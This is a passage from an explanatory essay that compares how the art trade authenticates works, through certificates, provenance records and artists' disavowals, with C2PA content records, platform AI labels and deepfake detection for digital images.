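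C2PA plans to support a quantum-resistant signature called ML-DSA once common cryptographic software does. ML-DSA relies on lattices, a kind of mathematical grid, and in November Anthropic published a new quantum attack on some lattice problems. A panel of cryptographers found that the attack does not break ML-DSA but expects the attack to improve (Cryptography Incident Review Group, *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography*, 2026). NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards. Britain's cyber security agency regards the lattice results as separate from the undisclosed discoveries (The Record, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*, 2026). The security expert Schneier was surprised that the NSA wanted such a fast move to quantum-resistant methods, because they are all relatively new (*NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum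 Cryptography*, 2026).

If someone broke a signature method, they could work out a camera's secret key from its public certificate and sign new fakes with it. They could date these fakes to years earlier, and if the timestamp authority used the same method, they could forge its timestamps too. A validator could not then tell a genuine signature made in 2026 from a forged one. Forged paper records, by contrast, tend to become easier to detect over time. Crowley's invoices became easier to expose once detectives could trace the history of a typeface, and laboratories keep finding new ways to test old ink and paper.

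An archive can protect its signed files by adding a new timestamp, based on a stronger method, before the old method fails. The new timestamp would show that the original signature existed before anyone could practically forge it. The C2PA standard lets people add timestamps to files that already have a manifest. But someone has to know that the old method is in danger and update the files in time, whereas the gallery's stock book only had to be protected from physical damage.

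## How does the art trade authenticate works that carry no trace of the artist?

A gallery's stock book is evidence about a painting, but since the 1960s some artists have made works for which the documentation matters more than the object. A connoisseur can't authenticate these works by eye, because the artist may never have touched them, and a laboratory would find only ordinary materials. They may be the art trade's closest precedent for digital images, whose copies are identical and whose pixels may not show who or what made them.

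Buskirk (2017), in *Public Experience/Private Authority*, traces this kind of authentication partly to the Minimalists, who often bought parts in shops or ordered them from factories. At first they made many works for temporary exhibitions and thought little about how to identify them later. When collectors began to buy the works, they wanted proof of what they owned. Dan Flavin, who arranged ordinary fluorescent tubes, standardised his paper certificates at the end of the 1960s. He used graph paper embossed with a company seal, and replaced some of the more casual certificates he had issued earlier. Donald Judd generally issued no certificates. From about 1970 his works instead carried a stamp with his name, the year, an order number and the fabricator's name or initials.

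### Instructions for a wall

Sol LeWitt began his wall drawings in 1968. He wrote the instructions, and other people usually drew or painted the result directly on a wall. The owner can paint over a drawing and have a new team make it again somewhere else. LeWitt compared the drawings to "a musical score that could be redone by any or some people". In Goodman's terms this would make them allographic, like music, where any correct performance is the work. But buyers and sellers still want each drawing to have one owner, and the paper certificate makes that possible.

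LeWitt and Chris D'Arcangelo first drew Wall Drawing #297, in white crayon on a yellow wall, at a Los Angeles gallery in October 1976. *Wall Drawing #297 (White crayon, Yellow wall)*, a Christie's sale listing, quotes the certificate that LeWitt signed. Under its terms, the certificate "is the signature for the wall drawing and must accompany the wall drawing" in any sale. Unlike a signature painted on a picture, the certificate is a separate sheet that someone can lose.

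Buskirk points out that the certificate and its diagram are the only things that change hands when someone sells a wall drawing. Auction houses have been slow to adjust. In 2007 Christie's illustrated one mainly with a photograph of the finished drawing. In 2014 Sotheby's used the certificate and diagram as the main picture for Wall Drawing #42, which sold for $437,000. Both firms still described the drawing as "accompanied by" its certificate, which implies that the buyer also receives a separate object.

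### A lost sheet of paper

In March 2008 the collector Roderic Steinkamp consigned the certificate for LeWitt's Wall Drawing #448 to the Rhona Hoffman Gallery in Chicago. Courthouse News reports that in early 2011 the gallery told him it was "lost and irretrievable". The gallery's insurer would not cover a "mysterious disappearance". Steinkamp sued in 2012 for at least $350,000. He argued that he needed the original certificate to sell the work, and that nobody could replace it because LeWitt had died in 2007.

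LeWitt had designed #448 in 1985 for a private house in Massachusetts, and anyone who knew the instructions could still have carried them out. But Steinkamp claimed to have lost the means of selling the result as a LeWitt. In a 2012 column for the magazine *Art Monthly*, now archived on the Artquest website, Henry Lydiate explained why a court would find this loss hard to value. LeWitt had made 1,259 wall drawings, and auction prices ranged from about $35,000 to $254,500. Lydiate found no evidence that anyone had sold one without its certificate, so there was no lower price for comparison.

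It was also unclear who could issue a replacement. In most countries the exclusive right to claim or deny authorship lasts for decades after an artist's death, but in the United States it ends when the artist dies. Lydiate concluded that people in the art market would apply whatever criteria they wished. According to Adler, the parties settled in July 2012 on undisclosed terms, so no court decided what the missing sheet was worth.

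LeWitt's certificates had been easier to replace during his lifetime. Buskirk found a 1985 letter that came with replacement certificates for the collector Giuseppe Panza. Carl Andre, who worked with sheet metal and other industrial materials, would not replace a lost certificate, but he would issue a "statement of authenticity" if the collector documented every previous owner and let Andre or a representative inspect the work. He was in effect accepting an ownership history in place of the missing certificate. The fee was two one-ounce gold coins for the first statement, three for the second, and so on.

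Flavin refused to reissue certificates, and so does his estate. Adler describes the case of the lawyer Stephen Susman, who bought a 1964 Flavin in 1992 and later lost its certificate. In 2006 Christie's told him that the work was worthless without it. Susman sued the estate, which thought that asking for a new certificate made no more sense than asking a painter to replace a lost painting. They settled, and in the same year Susman gave the Yale University Art Gallery a 1964 Flavin that matches the description of the one he bought. Adler believes it is the same work, now accepted as authentic again. The certificate's contents survived in a copy, which Adler reproduces, so Christie's evidently wanted the original sheet.

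### Sweets that visitors can take away

Felix Gonzalez-Torres made piles of wrapped sweets and invited visitors to take them. Each pile changes every day, so the sweets in it can't identify the work. "Untitled" (L.A.), from 1991, consists of green sweets with an ideal weight of 50 pounds. Its owners and borrowers have laid it out as a long rectangle, as a jagged line and in a bathtub. In 2015 the Crystal Bridges Museum paid more than $7 million for it.

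The certificate for a similar pile, "Untitled" (Loverboy), states that "its uniqueness is defined by its ownership", according to the art historian Miwon Kwon, quoted in *How Does Sturtevant's Candy Pour Work?* (2023). For certain works, the Felix Gonzalez-Torres Foundation continues the artist's practice of reissuing the certificate, and names the current owner in it whenever possible. The wording may change over time as people find better ways to describe the work. The foundation considers requests to replace lost certificates case by case.

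Some works by Felix Gonzalez-Torres can be in several places at once. The Felix Gonzalez-Torres Foundation treats each authorised version of his text portraits as the work itself, not as a copy. This is a useful precedent for digital files because even the art market accepts several simultaneous versions as authentic. But the arrangement relies on keeping track of one owner, and people looking at a news photograph don't usually care who owns it.

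Viewers also need to be able to check a work's certificate themselves. Gonzalez-Torres's certificates are private, so museum visitors can't find out how much freedom the curator had in arranging the sweets. Even Buskirk, an art historian who studies such documents, admits to feeling "a bit aggrieved" at being denied access to them.

### An artist disowns her work

In 2011 Cady Noland went to Sotheby's to see *Cowboys Milking*, a silkscreen on aluminium that she had made in 1990. It was due for auction within days, with an estimate of $250,000 to $350,000. Its corners were bent, and although a conservator had judged the work to be in very good condition, Noland disowned it and demanded that Sotheby's withdraw it. Sotheby's agreed, and the owner, Marc Jancou, sued Noland and Sotheby's for $26 million.

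Noland relied on the Visual Artists Rights Act, a 1990 US law that lets artists take their names off a work if someone has changed it in a way that would harm their reputation. Adler doubts that the law covers bent corners. The judges never had to decide whether it does, because Sotheby's contract allowed it to withdraw a work if it had any doubt about the attribution. In *Marc Jancou Fine Art Ltd. v Sotheby's, Inc* (2013), the New York Appellate Division upheld the withdrawal while calling Noland "the author of the artwork". Center for Art Law's *Marc Jancou's Case Against Artist Cady Noland Dismissed* (2013) reports that Jancou's claim against Noland herself also failed.

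Noland later disowned *Log Cabin Façade*, a wooden sculpture that a German collector had kept outdoors. According to Judge Oetken's opinion in *Noland v. Michael Janssen Gallery Pte., Ltd et al*, the wood rotted, and in 2010 a conservator replaced it with new parts from the original manufacturer in Montana. When Noland found out, she faxed the collector who owned it a handwritten letter with the words "THIS IS NOT AN ARTWORK." Her argument was stronger this time, since a sculpture with new logs could reasonably count as a copy. She lost in 2020 because US copyright law generally doesn't apply to events in Germany.

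According to Adler, it made no difference to the market whether Noland won in court, because nobody would buy a work she had disowned. Grossman LLP's *Suit Over Cady Noland Artwork Ends Without Significant Ruling on VARA* (2017) notes that the early lawsuits over both works left the extent of an artist's legal right to disown a work largely unexamined. But disowning a work may not always destroy its market value. In 2017 Richard Prince announced on Twitter that a portrait of Ivanka Trump was not his. Adler thinks this made the portrait more valuable, because Prince has long played with truth and lies in his art.

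### A certificate from the artist's own studio

A certificate from the artist's own studio does not always prevent a dispute over authenticity. In 1999 a collector went to the studio of the German painter Jörg Immendorff and paid 30,000 Deutschmarks for *Ready-Made de l'Histoire dans Café de Flore*, with a certificate. An assistant took the money and handed over the picture. The buyer's brother later put it up for auction, and it emerged that a collector in New Zealand owned a larger version from 1987. Immendorff had died in 2007, and his widow, Oda Jaune, asked a court to order the smaller picture destroyed.

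Keim's *Caveat artifex* describes how two Düsseldorf courts reached opposite results over a picture attributed to Immendorff. In 2012 the lower court ordered its destruction, relying on the art historian Siegfried Gohr, who thought someone had copied it from a larger version with a projector. Gohr testified that if one artist had painted both, he would have to resign as an art historian. In 2014 the appeal court reversed the order without deciding whether the picture was a forgery. The judges found that Immendorff had at least tolerated his assistants' sales, so the buyer could reasonably assume he had consented to this one.

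The appeal judges doubted both the certificate and the painting, so this is not a clear case of a genuine certificate for a doubtful work. Immendorff's dealer, Michael Werner, told The Art Newspaper in 2008 that "a certificate is even easier to fake than a painting." But even a genuine certificate might not have settled who painted the picture. Immendorff had a disease that gradually paralysed him, and in his last decade his assistants painted under his close direction. He was also known for selling signed copies of his own pictures. His signature on a certificate could have meant that he had painted the picture, that he had supervised it, or only that he was willing to sell it.

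### Authentic by the edition

A photographer can print the same negative any number of times, so the critic Walter Benjamin thought that "to ask for the 'authentic' print makes no sense". Art buyers still ask for authentic prints. Photographers sell limited editions and number each print, usually as a fraction, so that 3/10 is the third print of ten. All ten are authentic, but an identical-looking eleventh made by someone else without permission is not.

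These limits are weaker than they sound. Adler recounts the case of Sobel, a collector who owned limited-edition 16-by-20-inch prints by William Eggleston. In 2012 Eggleston reprinted some of his old images at 44 by 60 inches, and Christie's sold 36 of the new prints for $5.9 million, including eight of images in Sobel's collection. Sobel sued, but a court ruled in 2013 that New York law allowed Eggleston to make new editions of the same images.

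Collectors also care about a print's date. A print of Diane Arbus's photograph of a child with a toy hand grenade, made during her lifetime, sold for $785,000 in 2015. The highest price for one made after her death, by the only printer authorized to make them, was $229,000 in 2007. The gap may partly reflect a rising market.

Limiting an edition can make prints scarce because somebody has to make each one. But once a photograph is online, every viewer's device makes another copy, and a news agency wants as many viewers as possible.

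### Tokens and the oracle problem

Dealers in digital art have tried to restore scarcity with the non-fungible token (NFT), a unique entry on a blockchain that points to something else, usually a digital image. In March 2021 Christie's sold an NFT of a work by the artist Beeple for $69 million. The buyer of an NFT usually gets neither the copyright nor any control over the image, which anyone can still download.

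NFTs grew out of the paper certificate. In Outland's *Historical scale*, the curator Christiane Paul describes an early version that Kevin McCoy and Anil Dash presented in 2014. It combined a certificate of authenticity with a purchase agreement. Paul explains that the artwork is usually not on the blockchain. The token contains a link to a description on a server, and the description contains a link to the image. If either link breaks, the buyer still has the token but may not be able to use it to find the image.

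A blockchain is good evidence of which account holds a token and when it changed hands, but poor evidence of who made the picture, because that information comes from whoever registered it. Software developers call this the oracle problem, after their term for a source that supplies a blockchain with information about the outside world. The blockchain can protect this information from later changes, but can't check whether it was true when entered. If Otto Wacker had been able to register his 33 Van Goghs this way, buyers could have confirmed that nobody had altered his story about the Russian aristocrat, even though the story was false.

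Even an NFT's record of owners may reveal little, because many buyers use anonymous accounts. A seller could open one for an invented collector like Glafira Rosales's "Mr. X." NFTs work best for new images, because the blockchain can record their sales from the first one. For an older work, someone has to enter the earlier history, and a researcher has to check it in the usual way.

C2PA's signed records have a similar problem, as Adam Horshack showed when he got a Nikon to sign an AI-generated picture.

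### A paper certificate and a manifest compared

| | Paper certificate for an artwork | C2PA manifest for a file |
|---|---|---|
| Who issues it | The artist, or sometimes the estate | A device, program or company with a signing certificate |
| What ties it to the work | A title or number, with a description or diagram | A hash of the file |
| What happens if it is lost | The work may be unsaleable, and some estates refuse to issue another | That copy can't be verified directly, but other copies may still have the manifest |
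| How someone withdraws it | The artist disowns the work, and the trade hears about it | The issuer revokes the signing certificate, but validators may not check |
| Whether a copy is as good | No, buyers want the original sheet | Yes, if the file it describes is also unchanged |

Nothing physically ties a Flavin certificate to a particular set of tubes. This is deliberate, because tubes burn out and the owner has to replace them. A manifest that wasn't tied to a particular image or video would have a serious fault.

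The two documents also need opposite rules about copying. A collector wants only one original certificate to exist, because a second would let someone else claim to own the same wall drawing. Susman's photocopy was no use to Christie's. A manifest is useful because everyone who receives the file can have one, and an exact copy of a signed photograph passes the same checks as the file on the photographer's computer.

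LeWitt's certificate also helps determine what counts as the work. The same lines are a LeWitt if the owner has them drawn, but not if a stranger draws them. Apart from details such as the date of the first installation, the certificate does not describe past events, so there is little in it that could be false. A manifest can be wrong because it describes something that has already happened.

### Is authenticity a fiction?

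Adler uses many of these cases to argue that the art market invents authenticity rather than discovering it, and calls it "a mutually agreed upon fiction". The market needs a firm line between real and fake because a work can be worth millions if it is considered authentic and nothing if it is not. *Cowboys Milking* became unsaleable when Noland disowned it, and Susman's Flavin became unsaleable when he lost a piece of paper, though neither object had changed. These cases conflict with the way courts and dealers tend to think of authenticity, as a fact about the work that may be hard to discover. The rules also differ from one artist to the next.

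No laboratory test could show, for example, which version of Robert Morris's *Corner Piece* is the real one. Morris exhibited a plywood version in 1964 and afterwards got rid of it, since he thought he could always make another. He later became more interested in the objects themselves and remade the piece in fibreglass. The Guggenheim owns a damaged fibreglass version, but decided that a new plywood one would be truer to the work. It keeps the fibreglass version, which Morris made or authorised, in storage as an object of study.

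The argument is less convincing for older art. Wacker's pictures were not by Van Gogh, even when leading experts agreed they were. Adler accepts that science can sometimes prove a work is fake, and most of the article's main examples date from the 1960s or later. "Convention" might also be a better word than "fiction". Banknotes are valuable only because people accept them, but a genuine note is still different from a counterfeit.

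A dispute involving the painter Balthus shows that who made a work and whether it can be sold are separate questions. Balthus signed an affidavit denying that a work was his, possibly to spite his ex-wife. A New York court found significant evidence that he had made it and ruled that the question of authorship should go to trial. The president of the Art Dealers Association of America told the court that once a living artist repudiates a work, nobody can sell it.

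For a news photograph or video, the court's question is the important one. Whether a camera or a generator produced a file is a fact that nobody can change by agreement. A minister who disowns a genuine recording, as Noland disowned *Cowboys Milking*, does not change what was said in it.

Convention affects what people call a file. Phones process every picture heavily, so someone has to decide how much AI editing turns a photograph into an AI image. C2PA has separate codes for generated and AI-edited pictures, but a platform that shows only one label has to decide which pictures get it. Someone also has to decide which issuers belong on a trust list. If a camera maker's issuer is left off, a validator will not recognise the signatures on its photographs, even though the photographs are as real as any others.

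## What happens to genuine pictures that have no records?

Many paintings have gaps in their ownership history, and most photographers have never made a signed record. A missing record can make a painting hard to sell or a photograph hard to believe, even when the owner or photographer has done nothing wrong.

### The price of a gap

Antiquities have some of the largest gaps in their records. In 1993 the archaeologists David Gill and Christopher Chippindale studied the marble figures of the Cyclades, the kind that Andrew Crowley claimed to be selling. Archaeologists had excavated only around 140 of the roughly 1,600 known figures. Looters dug up many of the others and forgers presumably carved some, but it is often impossible to tell which is which without a recorded findspot. In 2000 Chippindale and Gill examined several celebrated private collections of classical antiquities and found that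 most of the objects had no recorded findspot either.

Documentation also affects what buyers pay. *In Art We Trust*, by the economists Li, Ma and Renneboog, compared auction results for artworks with different amounts of documentation, such as named earlier owners and past exhibitions. Better-documented works were more likely to sell and fetched higher prices. Some of the difference may have other causes, since museums tend to exhibit good pictures and auction houses do more research on expensive ones. But buyers have sound reasons to pay less for a picture with a gap in its records, because it may be a forgery, or it may be genuine but belong to the heirs of someone the Nazis robbed.

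### How 1970 became a cut-off date

In November 1970 UNESCO adopted a convention against the illicit import, export and sale of cultural property. It is an agreement between states and does not apply to earlier transfers. Museums later began using 1970 as a threshold for their own purchases. Since 2008 the Association of Art Museum Directors, a North American body, has told its members that they normally should not acquire an ancient object unless research shows that it left its probable country of discovery before 1970 or was legally exported after that.

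The rule is meant to make looting less profitable. Someone who digs up a vase today cannot honestly show that it was in a Swiss collection in 1969. If museums and careful collectors refuse to buy it, the vase is worth less and looters have less reason to dig for another. The rule works only if enough buyers follow it, and it gives sellers a reason to forge old invoices.

Provenance requirements also burden honest owners. Suppose a man bought a vase from a London dealer in 1955 and threw away the receipt. His family's vase now fails the same test as the looted one. The museum directors' guidelines allow some judgement in such cases, but a museum that acquires an object with an incomplete history is expected to publish the object so that anyone with a claim can come forward.

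A similar cut-off for photographs would work badly. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the first consumer camera with C2PA signing, Leica's M11-P, came out in October 2023, so almost every older photograph lacks a signed record. Most new ones do too. The rule would also deter fewer people, because someone posting a fake needs only an audience, not a buyer as a looter does. Even a photographer who did everything right could fail the test, because platforms often delete the record.

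### What platforms do with content records

In October 2025 reporters generated a video with OpenAI's Sora, checked that it had a content record and posted it on eight social platforms. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) reports that every platform removed the record. Only YouTube warned viewers, with the notice "Altered or synthetic content" in a description they had to click to see. Several of the companies involved help run C2PA.

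That test used only one video, but larger tests that autumn and the following spring also found many failures. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, published 516 posts with AI images and videos on five platforms in 2025, and the platforms correctly labelled only 169. It repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports improvement on every platform except Instagram.

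IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* (2026), a commentary from a standards body for the news industry, attributes some of the failures to companies writing the same information in different places. OpenAI and Google put the code for AI-generated media in a C2PA manifest, while Meta put it in ordinary photo metadata. LinkedIn appeared to read only the manifest and Instagram only the ordinary metadata. Pinterest checked both but missed Google's manifests, which were more complex than OpenAI's. IPTC recommends that generators write the information in both places.

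The latest audit, *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026), is more encouraging. On 21 September 2026 the researchers uploaded 17 files from ten popular AI tools, each file showing a person walking down a street. The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%.

| Platform | AI content labelled, March 2026 (Indicator) | AI content labelled, September 2026 (Rijsbosch and colleagues) |
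|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% | 82% |
| YouTube | about 50% | 63% |
| TikTok | about a third | 59% |
| X | not tested | 41% |
| LinkedIn and Pinterest | 67% each | not tested |

The two columns are not directly comparable, because the second test used more tools and far fewer files. YouTube's 63% is five videos out of eight. IPTC reports that YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI in March but missed the one OpenAI video in the September test.

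A label is also different from a record. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their own posts, they found that the platforms had removed most of the metadata and manifests, but the signals that Google's and OpenAI's tools check for had mostly survived. TikTok was the only platform that consistently added a record of its own label to the file. When someone downloads a labelled video from one of the other platforms and posts it elsewhere, the file will usually contain no record of the label.

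To study what people actually see, the same team collected 10,722 posts in August 2026 by searching for words such as "flood", "war" and "trump", along with some terms about AI, and examined 500 by hand. The platform had labelled 33% of the posts they judged to be deepfakes on politically or socially sensitive subjects. These deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views. The team defined deepfakes broadly, as realistic generated or manipulated content that could pass as genuine, and its members sometimes disagreed before agreeing on how to classify a post.

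None of these audits measured what share of viral or newsworthy pictures still has a signed record. The 33% figure is for labels on deepfakes, so it can't be used as an estimate of that share. The share is probably very small, since few cameras create signed records and most platforms remove them.

Platforms are still changing their rules for AI content. *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that in early December Instagram put more responsibility on creators to label AI images and videos. *Facebook expands AI disclosures* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Facebook will limit the reach of AI content without a label. Rules that rely on creators do little to stop people who want to deceive. X is instead testing automatic detection and tagging, as Hutchinson reported in November.

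### Trusting whatever has no AI label

A manifest is evidence when it is present, but a missing one says nothing either way, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out. The same is nearly true of AI labels. Suppose that 160 of 1,000 pictures are AI-generated, about the share found among misleading image posts on X, and that a platform labels a third of these and no real ones. It labels 53 pictures. Of the 947 without a label, 107 are still AI-generated:

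107 / 947 ≈ 11%

A missing label lowers the chance that a picture is AI-generated only from 16% to 11%. It should lower the chance that the picture is a deliberate fake even less, because a careful deceiver will avoid or remove any mark.

Viewers may not reason this way. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite studies in which AI labels helped people recognise synthetic content, and others in which they increased belief in misleading AI content that was unlabelled. If people see labels on some fakes, they may assume that someone has checked the rest. Labels can also reduce belief in true claims illustrated with an AI image.

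One example of the kind of video that can benefit is a TikTok clip that showed the White House with what sounded like Donald Trump berating his cabinet over documents about Jeffrey Epstein. The Star's *AI videos have flooded social media. No one was ready* (2025) reports that the clip had no AI label and that more than 3 million people viewed it within days. The view count does not show how many people believed it, or whether a label would have changed their minds.

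People also misread the signals that do appear. Ide and colleagues cite earlier research in which users confused the credibility of a content record with the credibility of the picture. Such users might take a valid record as proof that a scene was real. Blind users face an additional problem because C2PA's "CR" symbol is visual, and screen readers, which turn on-screen text into speech, often cannot read platforms' warning labels. In one study the team cites, misinformation warnings were ineffective for 72.4% of visually impaired users.

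The blind participants in Ide and colleagues' interviews relied mainly on sound and their usual assistive tools. Sighted participants could also look for distorted faces or strange movement. A silent AI video with an inaccessible label may therefore give a blind user no warning, unless the creator mentions AI in the title or description.

### Doubting whatever has no record

It is a mistake to treat a missing record as a sign of fakery. Young and colleagues warn that as content records become more common, legitimate media without them could be discredited. Arosha Bandara, a researcher at the Open University, told The Washington Post that in the worst case, people would mistrust all photography and video until someone authenticated it.

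Distrust of pictures without records would help anyone who wants to deny a genuine recording. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron called this advantage the "liar's dividend". As people learn that convincing fakes exist, a liar can more plausibly claim that a real video is fake, without having to produce a fake or tamper with anything.

In 2023, a family suing Tesla over a relative's fatal crash wanted to question Elon Musk about his recorded statements on the safety of the company's driver assistance system. Tesla's lawyers would not confirm that the recordings were genuine and argued that Musk, as a famous person, was a frequent target of deepfakes. The judge called the argument deeply troubling. In August 2024, Donald Trump claimed that Kamala Harris's campaign had used AI to invent a crowd at Detroit's airport, but journalists and many other people had filmed it.

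Such denials do not always work. *The Liar's Dividend*, by Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, describes experiments in which more than 15,000 American adults read or watched reports of real political scandals. Politicians gained some support by dismissing a written report as misinformation, but the tactic had little effect when people had seen video. The experiments took place before realistic AI video was widely available, so a denial may be more effective now.

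#### People who cannot make a record, or should not

WITNESS, an organisation that helps people film human rights abuses, raised the problem of missing records in its 2019 report *Ticks or It Didn't Happen*. If verified pictures come with a tick, viewers and courts may start to expect one. People who film abuses often have old or modified phones that cannot run the necessary software. Their footage would then look suspect next to footage from a well-equipped news organisation, or from the government they are accusing.

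Some people have good reason to avoid a record even if their equipment can make one. Masnick (2026) retells a scenario from a more recent WITNESS report, in which a documentary filmmaker uses C2PA software because her distributors require it, and enters her name, email address and country when she installs it. She later films evidence of corporate wrongdoing and wants to send it to reporters anonymously, but the record might identify her. WITNESS generally supports rules on AI transparency but objects to records that expose people unnecessarily.

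A picture may lack records because someone wanted to protect their identity. The art trade has long accepted that honest owners may want to stay anonymous, although Glafira Rosales exploited this by claiming that forged paintings came from a collector known only as "Mr. X". A newsroom that receives anonymous footage has to allow that the sender may be honest or a fraud.

Creators whose real pictures get an AI label have few ways to object. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of social media policies, found that only Pinterest and Vimeo had an appeal process for human-made work mislabelled as AI-generated. TikTok, Vimeo and YouTube tell users they cannot remove a label themselves.

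### Rebuilding a history afterwards

If a picture has no record, a researcher can try to reconstruct its history, as a provenance researcher does for a painting. Suppose an unsigned photograph of a flooded bridge starts to spread online. A checker might proceed as follows:

1. Run a reverse image search, which looks for copies of the picture and for similar ones. If a copy appeared three years ago, the photograph does not show this week's flood.
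2. Find the earliest upload, contact the person who posted it and ask for the original file. A photographer can often supply other pictures taken moments before and after.
3. Compare the bridge, signs and skyline with maps, satellite images and street photographs. The direction of the shadows can help to establish the time of day.
4. Look for other people who were there, and compare their accounts and footage with the picture.

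The last step usually provides the best evidence. An image generator can put a flood under a real bridge, so a matching location shows only that the bridge exists. Footage from strangers on both banks is much harder to fake, provided they really are independent of each other.

Unlike a pigment, a reliably dated upload gives the latest date someone could have made a picture. The disputed recordings of Musk included a public interview from 2016, before the word "deepfake" existed. A photograph that a newspaper printed in 2010 likewise cannot have come from one of today's generators, even if a detector flags it.

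These methods take time, and they work best for public events. If someone photographs a beating in a deserted alley, there may be no other witness, and the photographer may be too frightened to reply. Search engines also cover only part of the internet, so the earliest upload they find may be a copy.

### Three pairs from Leiden

Riezebos tried to reconstruct the histories of six digital pictures, grouped in three pairs. Each pair matched a digital painting by a human artist with an AI-generated picture of a similar subject. Riezebos scored every picture on ten criteria, such as whether the artist was identifiable and whether the tools were known, giving up to one point for each.

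| Subject | Digital painting | Score | AI-generated picture | Score | Detectors that called the painting fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain landscape | *Landscape*, Philipp Urlich | 7.5 | MakikoShop | 4 | 0 of 3 |
| Flower | *Belladonna of Sadness*, Alycia Rainaud | 7 | Rich Caravan | 7 | 3 of 3 |
| Pixel-art dogs | *6 Corgis*, Nadiapixel | 6.5 | Freepik | 7.5 | 1 of 3 |

Searching for earlier copies worked very well for Urlich's landscape. Three search engines found it on wallpaper sites, Pinterest and elsewhere. The earliest copy, dated 9 August 2020, was on Urlich's own ArtStation page, which also included sketches. The date alone is strong evidence that the picture did not come from a modern text-to-image generator, since none was publicly available yet.

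The same engines found no copy of *6 Corgis* or of MakikoShop's mountains. Riezebos traced both by searching for their file names, which would have failed if someone had renamed the files. The search for Rainaud's flower also found a copy offered by another seller on the shopping site Redbubble. A buyer who found only that listing could easily have credited the wrong person.

#### Why three pairs cannot show that there is no difference

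The scores measure how much documentation exists, so a high score does not mean that a human made the picture. Freepik's dog scored 7.5 partly because its metadata identified it as AI-generated and recorded the editing software. If nobody could find anything about a picture, it would still get one point, because the rubric gives half a point each for finding no watermark and no hidden data.

The digital paintings averaged 7.0 and the AI-generated pictures 6.2. Riezebos writes that the AI picture never scored higher than the painting it was paired with, but Freepik's dog did. A statistical test found no significant difference between the groups, and Riezebos repeats this as a finding in the thesis's abstract. With so few pairs, the test could have missed even a very large difference.

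The digital painting's lead was 3.5 points in the first pair, 0 in the second and −1 in the third. The average is 0.83, and the standard deviation, which measures how much the three values vary, is 2.36. The test divides the average by its standard error:

t = 0.83 / (2.36 / √3) ≈ 0.61

With three pairs, this gives a p-value of .60, far above the usual threshold of .05. The range of plausible values is more informative. The 95% confidence interval is

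0.83 ± 4.30 × 1.36, or about −5.0 to +6.7

On a ten-point scale, the results are compatible with digital paintings scoring almost seven points higher on average, or with AI-generated pictures scoring five points higher. Riezebos acknowledges that the sample is very small. Another weakness is that Riezebos knew which pictures were AI-generated before scoring them.

#### The flower that three detectors called fake

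All three detectors correctly identified the three AI-generated pictures, but they also labelled *Belladonna of Sadness* as fake. SightEngine gave a 99% likelihood that AI had made it, ZeroGPT 97% and Hive 84.5%. SightEngine attributed the picture to the generator Flux, while Hive rated Midjourney as the most likely source.

The file may have contributed to the error. Riezebos had downloaded it from an article about the artist, and its metadata showed that someone had exported it through the design program Canva. The metadata also named the website's content editor as the author. Nobody tested Rainaud's original file, so it is unclear whether the export misled the detectors or the style alone would have fooled them.

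The evidence for Rainaud's authorship comes from outside the file. She has posted art under the name Maalavidaa since 2016, and much of it has the same flowing colours. She posted this flower on Instagram on 4 June 2024. In interviews, she has described pouring inks and acrylics, photographing the result and finishing it on a computer. This makes her authorship very likely, but none of it documents how she made this picture. Her photograph of the poured paint, or a working file with its separate layers, would be better evidence than any of the detectors' scores.

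## Who vouches for a work, and who pays when they are wrong?

Three detectors wrongly labeled Alycia Rainaud's picture of a flower as fake, and the mistake cost the companies behind them nothing. In the art trade, an opinion about who made a picture can change its price by millions of dollars, and the person who gives that opinion may be sued even if it is right.

### Who has authority, and what they stand to gain

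No official body decides whether a painting is genuine. Owners in the United States may turn to a foundation or board that the artist set up, or to a recognised expert, who may also publish the artist's catalogue raisonné (Farmer, Buchwalter and Elpren, 2026, in *Art and Cultural Property Law 2026*).

The art market does not always follow a judge's ruling. In the 1990s, dealers sued over *Rio Nero*, a mobile they had bought as a work by Alexander Calder, claiming it was a copy. A table of cases kept by the International Foundation for Art Research (IFAR) records a judgment for the defendants. But Calder's former dealer, Klaus Perls, considered the mobile a copy, and the trade accepted his opinion over the judge's.

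Most of the people with the authority to vouch for a work also stand to gain from its attribution. An auction house earns more from an attribution that raises the price. Under Christie's *New York Conditions of Sale* (2026), the firm normally acts as the seller's agent and also charges the buyer 27% of the first $1.5 million of the winning bid. If a picture would sell for $1 million as a Bellini but $50,000 as the work of someone in his circle, the Bellini attribution would raise the buyer's fee from $13,500 to $270,000.

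An artist's estate may own hundreds of works whose value depends on how many others the market accepts as genuine. Scholars may need the estate's permission to use its archive. A laboratory often works for an owner who hopes the work is genuine, though other laboratories can repeat its measurements.

### The red self-portrait

The best-known dispute over a conflict of interest began in 2001, when the collector Joe Simon-Whelan submitted a red self-portrait to the Andy Warhol Art Authentication Board, which the Warhol Foundation had created in 1995. A New York Review of Books article that is highly critical of the board reports that the foundation and Warhol's estate had both accepted the picture earlier. The board stamped it "DENIED". Simon-Whelan researched its history and resubmitted it in 2003, and the board stamped it "DENIED" again. The board gave no reason either time.

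The picture was one of ten identical prints on canvas from 1965. Warhol had lent the publisher Richard Ekstract the transparent sheets that carried the image, in exchange for the use of expensive video equipment. A commercial printer made the pictures while Warhol was elsewhere. The board pointed out that they differed from his 1964 self-portraits, which were on linen instead of cotton. Simon's supporters replied that Warhol wanted pictures that looked machine-made and had sent the printer instructions.

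Warhol had signed and dated one of the ten pictures, dedicated it to his dealer, and approved it for his first catalogue raisonné. The board accepted the signature but ruled that the picture was not his work. An art historian whom the foundation paid as an expert witness suggested that Warhol might have signed it simply because it was a picture of him.

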